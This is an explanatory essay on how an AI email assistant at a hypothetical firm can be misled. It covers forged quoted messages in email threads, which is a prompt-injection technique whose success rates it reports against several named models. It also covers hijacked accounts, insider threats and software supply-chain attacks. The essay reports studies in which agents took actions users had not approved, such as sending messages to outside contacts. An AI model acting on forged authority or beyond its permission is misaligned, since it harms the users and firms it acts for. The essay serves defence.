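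Allowing so many attempts with expert feedback favours the attacker, but most of the success didn't depend on them, since the attacker's first email worked in 61.4 percent of cases. The best emails also worked on models that the attacker hadn't practised on, succeeding 63.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.4, 89.3 percent on GPT-5.2 and 92.6 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. The unauthorised action was sending an email, so these figures don't show how often an agent would release a payment.

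The most common strategy was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. In one example, the original email asserted that the assistant had clearance, and the model flagged it as a prompt injection. The rewritten email put the permission in a quoted message under the user's name, and the model treated it as an instruction she had "explicitly stated".

In a way, the model was right to look past the carrier to the apparent author, and to give the user's words more weight than an outsider's. But its only evidence that the user had written those words was a name the outsider had typed. Dates in quoted text are no more reliable. Some of the forged messages were dated after a real restriction, so the model treated them as replacing it.

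If Mara really sent a message quoted under her name, there should normally be a copy in her sent mail, and software could look for it before the model relies on the quotation. This check wouldn't expose an invented message from the supplier's director, because the firm can't search the supplier's mail.

A second version of the attack was supposed to rely on arguments, such as the harm that would follow if nobody replied, and avoid forged quotations and claims of prior agreement. It rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79 percent of cases on GPT-5.2. Some of the successful emails still claimed that the user had agreed, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat this result as exploratory. It is much weaker evidence than the result for forged quotations.

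### "Please do what she asks below"

People often forward requests because they want someone to carry them out, so an assistant can't simply ignore every request in quoted text. Suppose the supplier's sales manager asks Tom for a copy of last month's order and a delivery date. Tom forwards her email to the assistant with the line "please do what she asks below". He knows he didn't write the requests, but he wants the assistant to treat them as his own. An assistant that refused would fail at an ordinary office task. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the same point about the travel refund, where a defence that cuts off all outside content would also block a genuine approval. They argue more generally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests.

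A reasonable reading is that Tom has given an instruction and the sales manager has supplied the details. The assistant can then treat her requests as though Tom had typed them himself, but they carry only Tom's authority. If Mara lets Tom send out order copies but not change bank details, he can't authorise such a change with his covering line, however clearly the sales manager asks for it.

Tom also can't adopt a request he never saw, so his line can't sensibly cover invisible text or an attachment he didn't open. An assistant that works from the text as Tom's screen displayed it will come closer to what he meant. His line also doesn't confirm her factual claims, such as a statement that Mara has agreed to a higher price.

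All of this depends on Tom having written the covering line. The same words further down the thread could be part of an invented exchange. Since the firm's server holds the original email, software could compare it with the forwarded version to identify the words added from Tom's account, but a thief using the account could have typed them.

In two experiments, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how well models respect such limits when nobody is attacking them. In 300 scenarios, a user gave someone permission to make a certain kind of request, and that person later asked for something the permission didn't cover. Without earlier requests to learn from, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the out-of-scope request in 29.9 percent of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 32.2 percent and GPT-5.4 in 36.2 percent. After the models had seen one to ten legitimate requests, those rates fell to 7.0, 24.2 and 24.5 percent.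 The models still carried out more than 90 percent of permitted requests, so the drop wasn't simply due to a general reluctance to act. A record of what Tom usually asks for helps a model work out what Mara meant, but someone who could shape that record could also gradually widen what the model thinks she permitted.

The other experiment closely resembles Tom's email. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague forwarded a message from an outside contact and made two requests. The agent had authority for the first, such as updating an internal tracker. The user hadn't approved the second, which was to send something to the outside contact, such as a commitment to a vendor. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 percent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. The emails contained no forged permission. The agents apparently treated permission for the first request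 as covering the second because both arrived in the same thread.

When the user added that outside communication needed her approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 12 percent for GPT-5.2. Mara could give her assistant the same rule in one sentence, but she would then have to approve the delivery date and the order copy that Tom was entitled to send.

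## Trusted accounts taken over by attackers

The firm's server can show that a covering line came from Tom's account, but not that Tom typed it. In an account takeover, an attacker gains control of a genuine account, often by tricking its owner into entering the password on a fake login page.

### A genuine account with the wrong user

An email that a thief sends from Tom's account passes every authentication check and normally leaves a copy in Tom's sent mail. Searching that folder can expose a forged quotation, but here the search would find the message and seem to confirm that Tom wrote it. If the thief controls Mara's account instead, the thief's instructions reach the assistant under the name of its own user, whom it is supposed to obey.

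The thief can also read Tom's old mail and learn things an outsider would have to guess. It shows which suppliers the firm pays, how much and when, how Tom words his requests, and which requests the assistant has carried out without asking anyone.

If the assistant suspects that Tom didn't send the request, it can't reliably check by writing back to his address, because the thief receives the message too and can answer it and delete it before Tom looks.

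### Lateral phishing

In lateral phishing, an attacker uses a hijacked work account to send phishing emails to new victims. The main measurement is in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019), for which Ho, Cidon and colleagues examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. All the organisations were customers of Barracuda, where several of the researchers worked.

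The researchers found 1,902 phishing emails from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations, using user reports and their own detector. They had chosen 23 of the 92 organisations in the study because such attacks had already been reported there. Of the 69 they picked at random, 10 (14 percent) had at least one attack.

These figures allow a rough estimate of p, the chance that an attacker gains control of a given account in a year. The organisations had about 228,000 mailboxes, and the data covers either four or seven months for each organisation. This gives a rate of about 0.16 percent of mailboxes a year, well below the 1 percent used as an illustration earlier. With 150 trusted accounts, the chance of at least one takeover in a year would be about 21 percent instead of 78. The true rate could be higher, because the count leaves out attackers who sent no phishing emails or whose emails nobody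 caught. It could also be lower, because a quarter of the organisations were included in the sample because they had reported attacks. The formula's assumption that takeovers are independent also doesn't hold, since 20 of the 33 affected organisations had at least two hijacked accounts.

Ho and colleagues inferred that an attack had succeeded when an employee received a phishing email from a colleague and the employee's own account then sent closely related phishing emails, in most cases within two days. By this test, attackers used 17 of the 154 hijacked accounts (11 percent) to take over 23 more. The median was one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted. The true success rate is probably higher, because an attacker might use a new account without sending phishing emails from it, and the researchers couldn't see what happened at other organisations. The rate also doesn't apply to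 AI agents, because nearly all these emails were meant to get a person to click a link.

Most of the attackers made little use of what they could learn from the mailbox:

- 63 of the 154 accounts (41 percent) wrote to a wide range of people who mostly had no close connection with the account's owner.
- 39 (25 percent) wrote to colleagues across the organisation.
- 44 (29 percent) wrote to at least a third of the people the owner had emailed in the previous month.

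Two of the remaining eight wrote to other organisations in the same industry. Only 7 percent of incidents involved a message tailored to the recipient or organisation. The rest used generic stories, mainly about a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account. In 2018, an attacker who wanted to write a convincing personal email had to read through the mailbox first. Attackers can now have a language model do that with little effort, so targeted messages may be more common today.

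Some attackers tried to look genuine. People replied to 107 of the hijacked accounts, and in 27 cases the attacker wrote back to reassure them, sometimes with a made-up explanation of what the document was about. Attackers using 30 of the accounts deleted phishing emails or replies within 30 seconds of sending or receiving them.

### Thread hijacking and vendor email compromise

In thread hijacking, the attacker replies within a real exchange. Suppose the thief finds a long discussion of a large order between Tom, Mara and the supplier in Tom's mailbox. The thief adds a message with new bank details. The fraudsters who posed as executives in August 2026 had to invent their conversations, but here every message except the last is genuine, and the firm's own records confirm this. Even if Tom regains his account, the thief can continue from a lookalike address with a saved copy of the thread.

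The hijacked account may also belong to the supplier. Security companies call this vendor email compromise. The thief waits until an invoice is due and then asks the customer to pay into a different bank account. Tom's own email account is secure, and the message he forwards came from the supplier's mail system, with the correct address.

Official statistics place this fraud within a wider category, business email compromise, which also includes attacks on private individuals and emails that merely imitate someone the victim knows. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives these figures:

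| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Only investment fraud cost victims more in 2025. The report doesn't separate hijacked accounts from imitations, or suppliers from other senders, so the $3.05 billion includes more than vendor email compromise. The figure also excludes losses that victims didn't report to the centre.

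Most of the money moved by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop, and victims have to act quickly to get it back. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers of various kinds, worth $1.16 billion, and froze 58 percent of the money.

One of its cases began in March 2025, when a buyer in Missouri about to complete a property purchase received an email from the "title company" with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The team got the receiving account frozen. In April, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account after a similar fraud. The receiving bank caught the second fraud because it recognised the account, not because of anything in the email. It asked the sending bank to check the instructions, and the sending bank recalled the transfer.

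### Payroll diversions at US universities

In October 2025, Microsoft described a group it calls Storm-2657, which had been stealing the salaries of university employees in the United States. The attackers targeted profiles in Workday, a personnel and payroll system.

The attackers first sent emails about an illness on campus, a misconduct report or staff benefits, which led recipients to fake login pages. Some of the accounts they took over had no multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. In other cases, the fake page collected both the password and the code.

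Workday relied on the university's login system, so an attacker who could log in as an employee could also open that person's payroll profile. The attacker changed the bank account, and the employee's next salary payment went to the attacker. Workday emailed the employee about the change, but the attacker had already set up a mailbox rule that hid or deleted such warnings. The attackers also registered their own phones to receive login codes, so they could log in again without the employee's approval.

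The attack also relied on the trust of the employees' colleagues. From March 2025, the group used 11 hijacked accounts at three universities to send phishing emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. At one organisation, about 10 percent of 500 recipients reported the email as suspicious. Such reports are a useful defence because even one can alert the security team, but if a thief wrote only to Mara's assistant, there would be no other recipients to report the email.

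Microsoft doesn't say how long the payroll changes went unnoticed. An employee whose warning had been deleted might have had no reason to check until payday. One example in Microsoft's report shows a thief creating a mailbox rule and changing payroll details on 14 August, so the campaign lasted at least five months.

No single event ended the thefts. Microsoft contacted some of the affected organisations and told them how to lock the thieves out by resetting passwords and removing the phones and mailbox rules the thieves had added to the accounts. Workday told The Record that employers should "add extra steps around sensitive changes like payroll". Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* describes another group that diverted Canadian employees' salaries in the same way.

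Emailing the supplier whenever someone changes its bank details might not protect Mara's firm. The universities had a similar safeguard, and it failed because the warning went to an account the thief controlled.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Attackers can also take over the access that one program has to another. Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites, belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many companies that used Drift had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support requests. The connection used OAuth tokens, credentials that let a program use another service without a person logging in each time. Salesforce accepted the token itself as authorization, so anyone with a copy could read whatever Drift could read.

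According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by the security company Mandiant, the intrusion began on 22 March 2025. Between March and June, the attackers used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code storage service, to download material and add a guest user. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

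*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August to at least 18 August the attackers used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce customers, then searched it for passwords and access keys to other systems. On 9 August they also read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that companies had connected to Drift. Elastic, a software company, found that the breach had exposed one of its mailboxes but not its Salesforce data. The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) gives Google's count of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

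The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published an account of its own case. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and spent hours on 14 August learning how the support team worked and how much data the system would release at a time. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Customers had sometimes pasted credentials into their support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

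Salesloft and Salesforce ended the thefts from Salesforce on 20 August, about five months after the first intrusion, by cancelling Drift's Salesforce tokens. In a notice that day, Salesloft told customers to reconnect the two services but did not mention the token theft, Krebs on Security (2025) reports. On 23 August, 11 days after the first login, Cloudflare learned that it was a victim. Google cancelled the email tokens later that month, and Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September.

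The Drift breach is close to the extreme case of correlated compromise. Hundreds of unconnected companies lost data in the same ten days because they had all trusted the same supplier. Excellent passwords and alert staff would not have helped a company, but restricting where the token could be used from would have.

The attackers could use the chatbot's access directly, so they did not need to trick it. Mara's assistant must also hold credentials for her mailbox and the payment system, and training the model to resist hostile text does not protect them. No agent acted on an email from a hijacked account in either the payroll or the Drift case. The closest parallel is Workday, which changed bank details for anyone with a valid login, much as Mara's assistant would for anyone using Tom's account.

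### Signals that remain, and how they fail

The time an email was sent is a poor clue to whether an attacker has taken over the account. Ho and colleagues found that attackers sent 98 percent of the phishing emails they studied on weekdays, and mostly during the account owner's usual hours. More useful signals are what the email asks for, where any money would go and how the sender wants to communicate.

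An unusual request is worth checking, since a thief usually wants something the owner has never asked for. If Tom has only ever ordered stationery, a request for the firm's customer list should stand out. But honest people also make unusual requests, and attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. The detector that Ho and colleagues built caught 87 percent of the known incidents in its test period and wrongly flagged fewer than four emails in every million, but only 23 percent of its alerts were real attacks. It also relied heavily on links to obscure websites and a large number of recipients, and a thief can send one assistant a request for new bank details without either. A patient thief can also copy the form of Tom's earlier requests, or start with harmless requests so that a later harmful one seems normal.

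A new payee is a stronger signal of payment fraud, because the thief has to get the money into an account they can use. Software can also detect it easily without understanding the email. However, suppliers do change banks, and staff who see many genuine changes may approve a fraudulent one by habit. The signal also disappears once the assistant has updated the supplier's record, so the check has to happen when the record changes. Even then, the new account may look respectable. In the Missouri case, it belonged to a victim of another scam, whom the thieves had told to pass the money on. The signal doesn't help detect data theft, as with Drift, because there is no payee.

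The last signal is a changed channel, such as a request to continue on a new phone number, a login from an unfamiliar place or a newly registered phone. In the Drift thefts, Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of IP addresses and that they should treat any other login as suspect. The addresses the attacker used to log in to Cloudflare's system are on Salesloft's list of malicious addresses, so a rule that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's published addresses would have blocked those logins. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions.

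But people travel and replace their phones, so the same rule would often block an honest employee. A thief with access to Tom's mailbox also has no reason to change channels, since the existing thread is more convincing than a new one. If the assistant sends a code to the phone registered on Tom's account, that phone may belong to the thief, as it did at the universities.

Mara can avoid this with out-of-band confirmation, which means checking a request through a channel that its sender doesn't control. She could call a number she had before the email arrived, but not one from the email's signature, because the thief can edit it. Even the old number can fail, because an attacker may have taken it over. The FBI's definition of business email compromise includes the takeover of phone numbers and virtual meeting applications.

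## Insider-threat research and the trusted person who does harm

A phone call can reveal that someone has stolen Tom's account, but not that Tom himself is dishonest or mistaken. Security researchers call someone with legitimate access an "insider", and much of their work concerns how much damage each insider could do, which Mara hasn't asked.

### Degrees of access

Most researchers once divided people into insiders and outsiders by which side of a boundary they were on. Bishop and Gates rejected this division in *Defining the Insider Threat* (2008), pointing out that contractors and mobile devices had blurred the boundary. They also found that a RAND report defined an insider in one place as a trusted person with access and in another as anyone with access, privilege or knowledge.

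In their scheme, a person is an insider with respect to a particular resource, and can be more or less of one. Alice may have more access than Bob to one set of files and less to another. If both work remotely and the concern is someone taking printed documents out of the building, neither of them is an insider, but the janitor is.

To rank people, an organisation lists everything important that each person can reach, whether in the building or online. Executives and security staff then put a value on each set of access according to the damage its misuse could do. Someone who can reach everything a colleague can, and more, ranks above that colleague. If each can reach something the other can't, the ranking depends on the values. With invented figures, the result for Mara's firm might be:

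| Person | Access | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | Places orders, changes supplier records, releases payments | $200,000 |
| Tom | Places orders, has the assistant change supplier records | $60,000 |
| Cleaner | Can take printed contracts from the office | $5,000 |
| Junior clerk | Orders stationery through the assistant | $500 |

Mara ranks above Tom whatever the values are, because her access includes all of his. Tom and the cleaner each have access that the other lacks, so Tom ranks higher only because of the values. A list of approved senders would treat Tom and the clerk identically, even though misuse of Tom's access could cost 120 times as much.

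Tom's rank comes from Mara's instruction to the assistant. He has no login to the payment system, so a firm that looked only at computer permissions would rank him near the bottom. Bishop and Gates warn that existing access records aren't enough to define a threat. An agent that acts on emails makes those records even less adequate, because everyone whose instructions it follows can use some of its permissions.

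The scheme ranks people by what they could do, not by how likely they are to do it. Bishop and Gates proposed it in a short paper without testing it on real incidents, and the ranking is only as good as the values it is based on. In *Case Studies of an Insider Framework*, Bishop, Engle and colleagues (2009) argue that a graduated model also helps with social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates people into helping. A yes-or-no definition of an insider treats the fraudster who writes to Tom as an outsider, whereas a ranking by access counts whatever part of Tom's access the fraudster can persuade him to use on the fraudster's behalf.

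### Malicious, negligent and deceived insiders

The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, by Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), comes from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program, which has collected more than 3,000 insider cases. The guide covers both deliberate and unintentional harm. Tom would be a malicious insider if he invented the supplier's note. He would be negligent if he knew he should check new bank details and didn't, and deceived if he took reasonable care but a good forgery fooled him. In practice, negligence and deception often overlap.

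Australia's privacy regulator, which has no security product to sell, publishes counts that roughly match these types. Organisations covered by the country's privacy law must report any data breach likely to cause serious harm. IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs* (2026) gives these causes for the 670 breaches reported between July and December 2025:

- human error: 194 (29 percent)
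- social engineering or impersonation: 88 (13 percent)
- a rogue employee or other insider threat: 34 (5 percent)

Hacking and other cyber incidents made up most of the rest. The match is loose, because an impersonator may deceive someone outside the organisation, and some deceived employees may appear under hacking. Employers also never discover some thefts. The malicious cases tended to be small. The regulator's *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* (OAIC, 2025) shows that the median insider breach in the same months affected 18 people, compared with 41 for social engineering and 182 for cyber incidents.

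Those counts cover personal data. The largest collection of cases involving financial loss is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body whose members report frauds they have investigated. The 2,402 cases in the report had a median loss of $104,000, and a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

The cost estimates that cover all three types come from a study of 354 organisations sponsored by DTEX, which sells security products. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* (2026) reports average annual costs of $10.3 million for negligence and mistakes, $4.7 million for malicious insiders and $4.5 million for stolen credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* (2026) describes the last group as "outsmarted" employees, such as phishing victims.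 These averages are too high for a typical company because the study included only organisations that had had at least one serious insider incident.

Carelessness ranks well ahead of malice in both the Australian counts and the DTEX costs. If that is right, Mara would gain little from confirming that Tom is honest. Limiting what his emails can make the assistant do would help whether he was lying, careless or fooled.

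Such limits are still needed for people with a long record, because misplaced trust in them tends to be more expensive. In the ACFE's cases, the median loss was $50,000 when the fraudster had worked for the organisation for less than a year and $200,000 after more than ten years. The report covers only frauds, so these figures don't show whether long-serving staff steal more often. Long service also often brings a senior post with more access, which may partly explain the larger losses.

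### The trust trap

Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, describe how trust can hide the evidence against it. The three CERT researchers modelled 30 cases in which insiders, many of them former employees, sabotaged an organisation's systems or data or set out to harm someone there. They call one pattern the trust trap:

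1. Managers trust an employee, so they skip some monitoring or let it lapse when they are busy.
2. With less monitoring, they discover fewer warning signs, such as a secret account or missing backups.
3. Because they discover fewer signs, they believe the risk is low, whatever the actual risk is.
4. The apparent safety increases their trust, and they monitor even less.

The loop continues until an attack is too big to miss. In an earlier simulation, Martinez Moyano and colleagues (2006) combined the trust trap with two other loops. In one, managers who detect little see no reason to invest in detection. In the other, an employee whose violations go unnoticed feels safer and tries more.

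The 30 cases only partly fit the trust trap. In 87 percent, the organisation failed to detect technical steps the insider had taken towards the attack, which is consistent with the loop. But supervisors or coworkers had already noticed worrying behaviour in 97 percent of the insiders. Organisations often saw those signs and ignored them, and more monitoring wouldn't have fixed that. Because all 30 cases ended in sabotage, they can't show how often managers trust employees without coming to harm. Moore and colleagues say such comparisons can't be generalised with any confidence.

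An agent that learns from uneventful exchanges could repeat the loop. Suppose Mara's assistant at first checks with the supplier whenever Tom requests a change, and records each exchange as a success if nobody complains. As the successes add up, it checks less often. It then catches fewer frauds, and because a diverted payment may go unnoticed for weeks, Tom's record appears to improve.

An assistant that counts unchecked requests as honest will underestimate the risk of the next one. Suppose it has handled 100 of Tom's requests, checked ten and found nothing wrong. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a rate from few observations, adds one to the number of bad cases and two to the total. If the assistant counts all 100 requests, it estimates a 1/102 chance that the next one is bad, or about 1 percent. If it counts only the ten it checked, it estimates 1/12, or about 8 percent.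 After 1,000 requests and no further checks, the first estimate falls to about 0.1 percent, while the second stays at about 8 percent. The higher figure mostly reflects how little the assistant knows, which is a good reason to keep checking.

Tom's history still has some value. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that models that had seen earlier legitimate requests kept more closely to what a user had permitted. But a clean history is a poor reason to stop checking, especially since anyone who steals Tom's account inherits it.

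Moore and colleagues recommend logging some activity for everyone and watching an employee more closely once something raises suspicion. Closer watching alone wouldn't break the loop, because suspicion depends on what earlier monitoring found. Software can avoid this dependence by checking a fixed share of requests at random, however good the sender's record is.

### Splitting up the power to act

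Separation of duties means dividing a process among several people so that nobody can commit fraud or sabotage alone. For example, one programmer writes a change, another reviews it and a third tests it. Gardner and colleagues describe an executive director who could write cheques and edit the accounts without anyone else having to verify his changes. He paid himself, entered the names of regular suppliers as the payees and altered the bank statements to match. A court ordered him to repay $400,000.

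That case shows how a missing control can help a thief, but not how much fraud the control prevents. The ACFE's comparisons give a better indication. PBMares, an accounting firm, reports that the ACFE attributed 33 percent of frauds to a lack of controls, 19 percent to someone overriding them and 18 percent to a lack of management review. According to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* (2026), median losses were 55 percent lower in organisations with management review, and 50 percent lower both in those with surprise audits and in those with a formal code of conduct. A code of conduct can't by itself block a payment, so some of the difference is probably due to the kind of organisation that adopts such measures.

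The two-person rule is a strict form of separation that requires two people to take part in a task, as when two bank officials must sign a large cheque. Gardner and colleagues plausibly argue that people are less likely to do harm if they need an accomplice, but some find one. In another of their cases, a clerk at a motor vehicle department and three accomplices issued more than 1,000 fraudulent driving licences over more than five years. One insider took the money in the car park and another processed the application. In the ACFE's data, the median loss was $55,000 for a single fraudster and $324,000 for three or more. Colluding staff may get past controls that would stop one person, or bigger frauds may need more people.

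A second approver can also fail without collusion. When Mara releases a payment her assistant prepared, the account number she sees comes from the record that Tom's email changed. Her approval independently checks the bank details only if she compares them with a source other than that record, such as an old contract.

Least privilege means giving people only the access they need for their work. In the sabotage cases that Moore and colleagues modelled, 93 percent of the insiders exploited weak access controls. In a wider set of 49 cases, 57 percent of the insiders had no authorised access at the time of the attack. Those who had left the organisation often got back in through shared accounts or other routes that the organisation had overlooked when they left. Gardner and colleagues add that some sales staff who stole trade secrets had unnecessary access to products under development. None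 of these figures comes from comparing organisations that restricted access with similar ones that didn't, but the case for least privilege is also partly logical, because people can't misuse access they don't have and can't get.

The CERT guide advises organisations to review everyone's access at least once a year and whenever someone changes jobs, because organisations often grant new access without removing the old. It recommends building the controls into computer systems where possible, since staff can easily get round a written policy. It also recommends restricting executives' access, because executives are common targets for social engineering. The guide acknowledges that small organisations may not have enough people to divide the work. The ACFE found the highest median loss, $126,000, in organisations with fewer than 100 employees.

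### How far the comparison with employees holds

Insider-threat programmes have barely begun to consider AI agents. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, revised its insider-threat guide in September 2026. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers its use to deceive employees but not the risk from agents that have their own access.

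Agents are easier to control than employees in one respect. Moore and colleagues say that an organisation usually can't monitor everything each employee does. An agent acts through tools, so software can record every call and hold back the risky ones with little effort. The same rule can apply to the managing director and a new clerk. This matters because the median fraud by an owner or executive in the ACFE's cases cost $475,000, compared with $50,000 for an ordinary employee.

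An agent that sees only Tom's emails lacks information his colleagues may have, such as that he has started drinking or fallen out with his manager. The ACFE found that tips exposed 43 percent of frauds, nearly three times the share of the next most common method, and that over half of the tips came from employees. It also reports that 84 percent of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, though this figure is less useful than it sounds because plenty of honest people also drink or argue with their managers. Still, a colleague worried about Tom needs a way to tell Mara, and Mara needs a way to reduce what the assistant will do for him.

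Watching Tom himself more closely would carry its own risks. CERT researchers warn in *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives* that excessive controls can alienate staff and so make insider threats worse. Moore and colleagues likewise found that punishing a resentful employee can deepen the resentment. Mara can avoid much of this risk by monitoring the assistant's actions instead of Tom. The assistant's log would still record what he asked for, but if Mara reviews only consequential actions, such as changes to bank details, she will see little of how he spends his day.

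## Supply-chain attacks through trusted suppliers

Mara's assistant also depends on people she has never emailed. The program that fetches her mail and the one that extracts text from PDF invoices both contain components by other programmers, who used other people's components in turn. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises one of these components to reach everyone who relies on it. A firm that installs a component usually installs its later versions too, often automatically, so it is trusting whoever can release the next version, who may not be the developer it originally trusted.

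### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of data compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan gained control of it. Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021, then many useful ones. In spring 2022, other correspondents complained that Collin was too slow and should hand over the project. The attacker probably invented them, since many of their addresses appear nowhere else online. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his work, and that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023.

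The backdoor came in version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch. It let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in, through OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ itself, but Debian and several other Linux distributors had modified it to work with systemd, a component that did. Most server owners had probably never heard of Collin or Jia Tan, but they relied on Debian, Debian's version of OpenSSH relied on systemd, systemd relied on XZ, and Collin had come to rely on Jia Tan.

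A programmer found the backdoor after the usual security checks had missed it. He noticed that logins on his test system were using too much processing power, and traced the cause to XZ. In one comparison, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He announced the discovery on 29 March, 34 days after the release, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). By then the backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux, and according to O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source*, they never did any damage. If the attacker's code had been slightly faster, the backdoor might have reached the stable editions that companies run.

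### tj-actions and reviewdog

In the XZ case one person abused a position of trust. The attackers who compromised tj-actions/changed-files in March 2025 instead went from project to project, stealing the credentials for the next one each time. All the projects used GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's routine jobs, such as testing new code, automatically. These jobs often hold access tokens, and they can call ready-made components from other projects. Gil, Hahami and colleagues, in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, traced the chain backwards to its start:

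1. In November 2024, a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that finds errors in code, put a personal access token into an automated job. Eight days later, the attackers submitted a code change that made the job reveal it.
2. On 11 March 2025, they used this token to let an account of their own into SpotBugs' main project. There they stole the token of a second maintainer, who also worked on reviewdog, a code-review tool.
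3. The same day, they redirected a version label of a reviewdog component to hostile code. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) gives a window of 109 minutes.
4. One of tj-actions' own jobs ran the reviewdog component and leaked a token that could change tj-actions/changed-files.
5. On 14 March, the attackers used changed-files to obtain a token for a Coinbase project that helps AI agents carry out blockchain transactions. Coinbase shut them out and reported no damage.
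6. Less than two hours later, they attacked everyone else. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, reports that they attached the hostile code to all 361 of the component's version labels.

The security company StepSecurity noticed the last step on the day it happened, 98 days after the first theft. Gil and colleagues did not publish the connection to SpotBugs until 2 April.

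More than 23,000 code repositories used changed-files, but less than 1 percent of them are known to have leaked secrets. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* gives figures from Endor Labs, a security company. Of 5,416 repositories that referred to the component, 614 ran it during the attack and 218 leaked secrets. Most of the secrets were tokens that expired when the job finished, SecurityWeek adds. Gil and colleagues also counted nearly 160,000 dependent repositories that might have been at risk at the third level of the reviewdog component's dependency tree. The attackers could have done much more harm if their code had done something worse than print secrets in a log.

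### Worms that spread through publishing rights

Attackers have since automated the step from one project to the next. Shai-Hulud, which appeared in 2025, is a worm that spreads through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes the cycle that it and its successors follow. A developer installs an infected package, whose installation script searches the machine for credentials. If it finds any that can publish packages, the worm releases infected versions of every package they cover. Other developers install those because they trust the publisher, and the cycle repeats without further work by the attacker.

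ChainDrop, a relative of Shai-Hulud, spread in the same way in August 2026. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a report on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a higher count from the security company Aikido. The attack began with keyv, a data-storage package that 1,703 other packages use. The attackers took over the automated process that builds keyv's releases and published a malicious version through npm's "trusted publishing", which lets a registered build process release a package without a stored password. npm accepted the release because it did come from keyv's own build process.

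The affected packages have two billion installs a month, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). Three packages with about 150 million downloads a week each account for nearly all of that. The figure covers every version in normal use, so far fewer people must have installed a bad release.

Scanning has not stopped these worms. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September 2026, Aikido found four new npm releases containing a Shai-Hulud program that researchers had already documented. The program had got past npm's malware scanning.

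These attacks now reach AI agents. ChainDrop wrote itself into the settings of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, two AI coding tools, to stay on a developer's machine. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner that many of the victims had installed as a precaution. According to Semgrep's *Hackers Supply Chain Attack Moves From npm to PyPI*, the group used credentials stolen through Trivy to tamper with components from Checkmarx, another security company. The campaign then reached LiteLLM, a gateway through which programs connect to AI models. Trend Micro points out that such gateways are valuable to thieves because they hold many access keys in one place, but it doesn't think the group was looking for AI systems in particular.

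### Skills, plug-ins and tool servers

An agent also has suppliers, including whoever writes its skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Mara might install one for processing invoices. A skill's main file, SKILL.md, is written in ordinary language, so a malicious author can attack through the instructions as well as the code.

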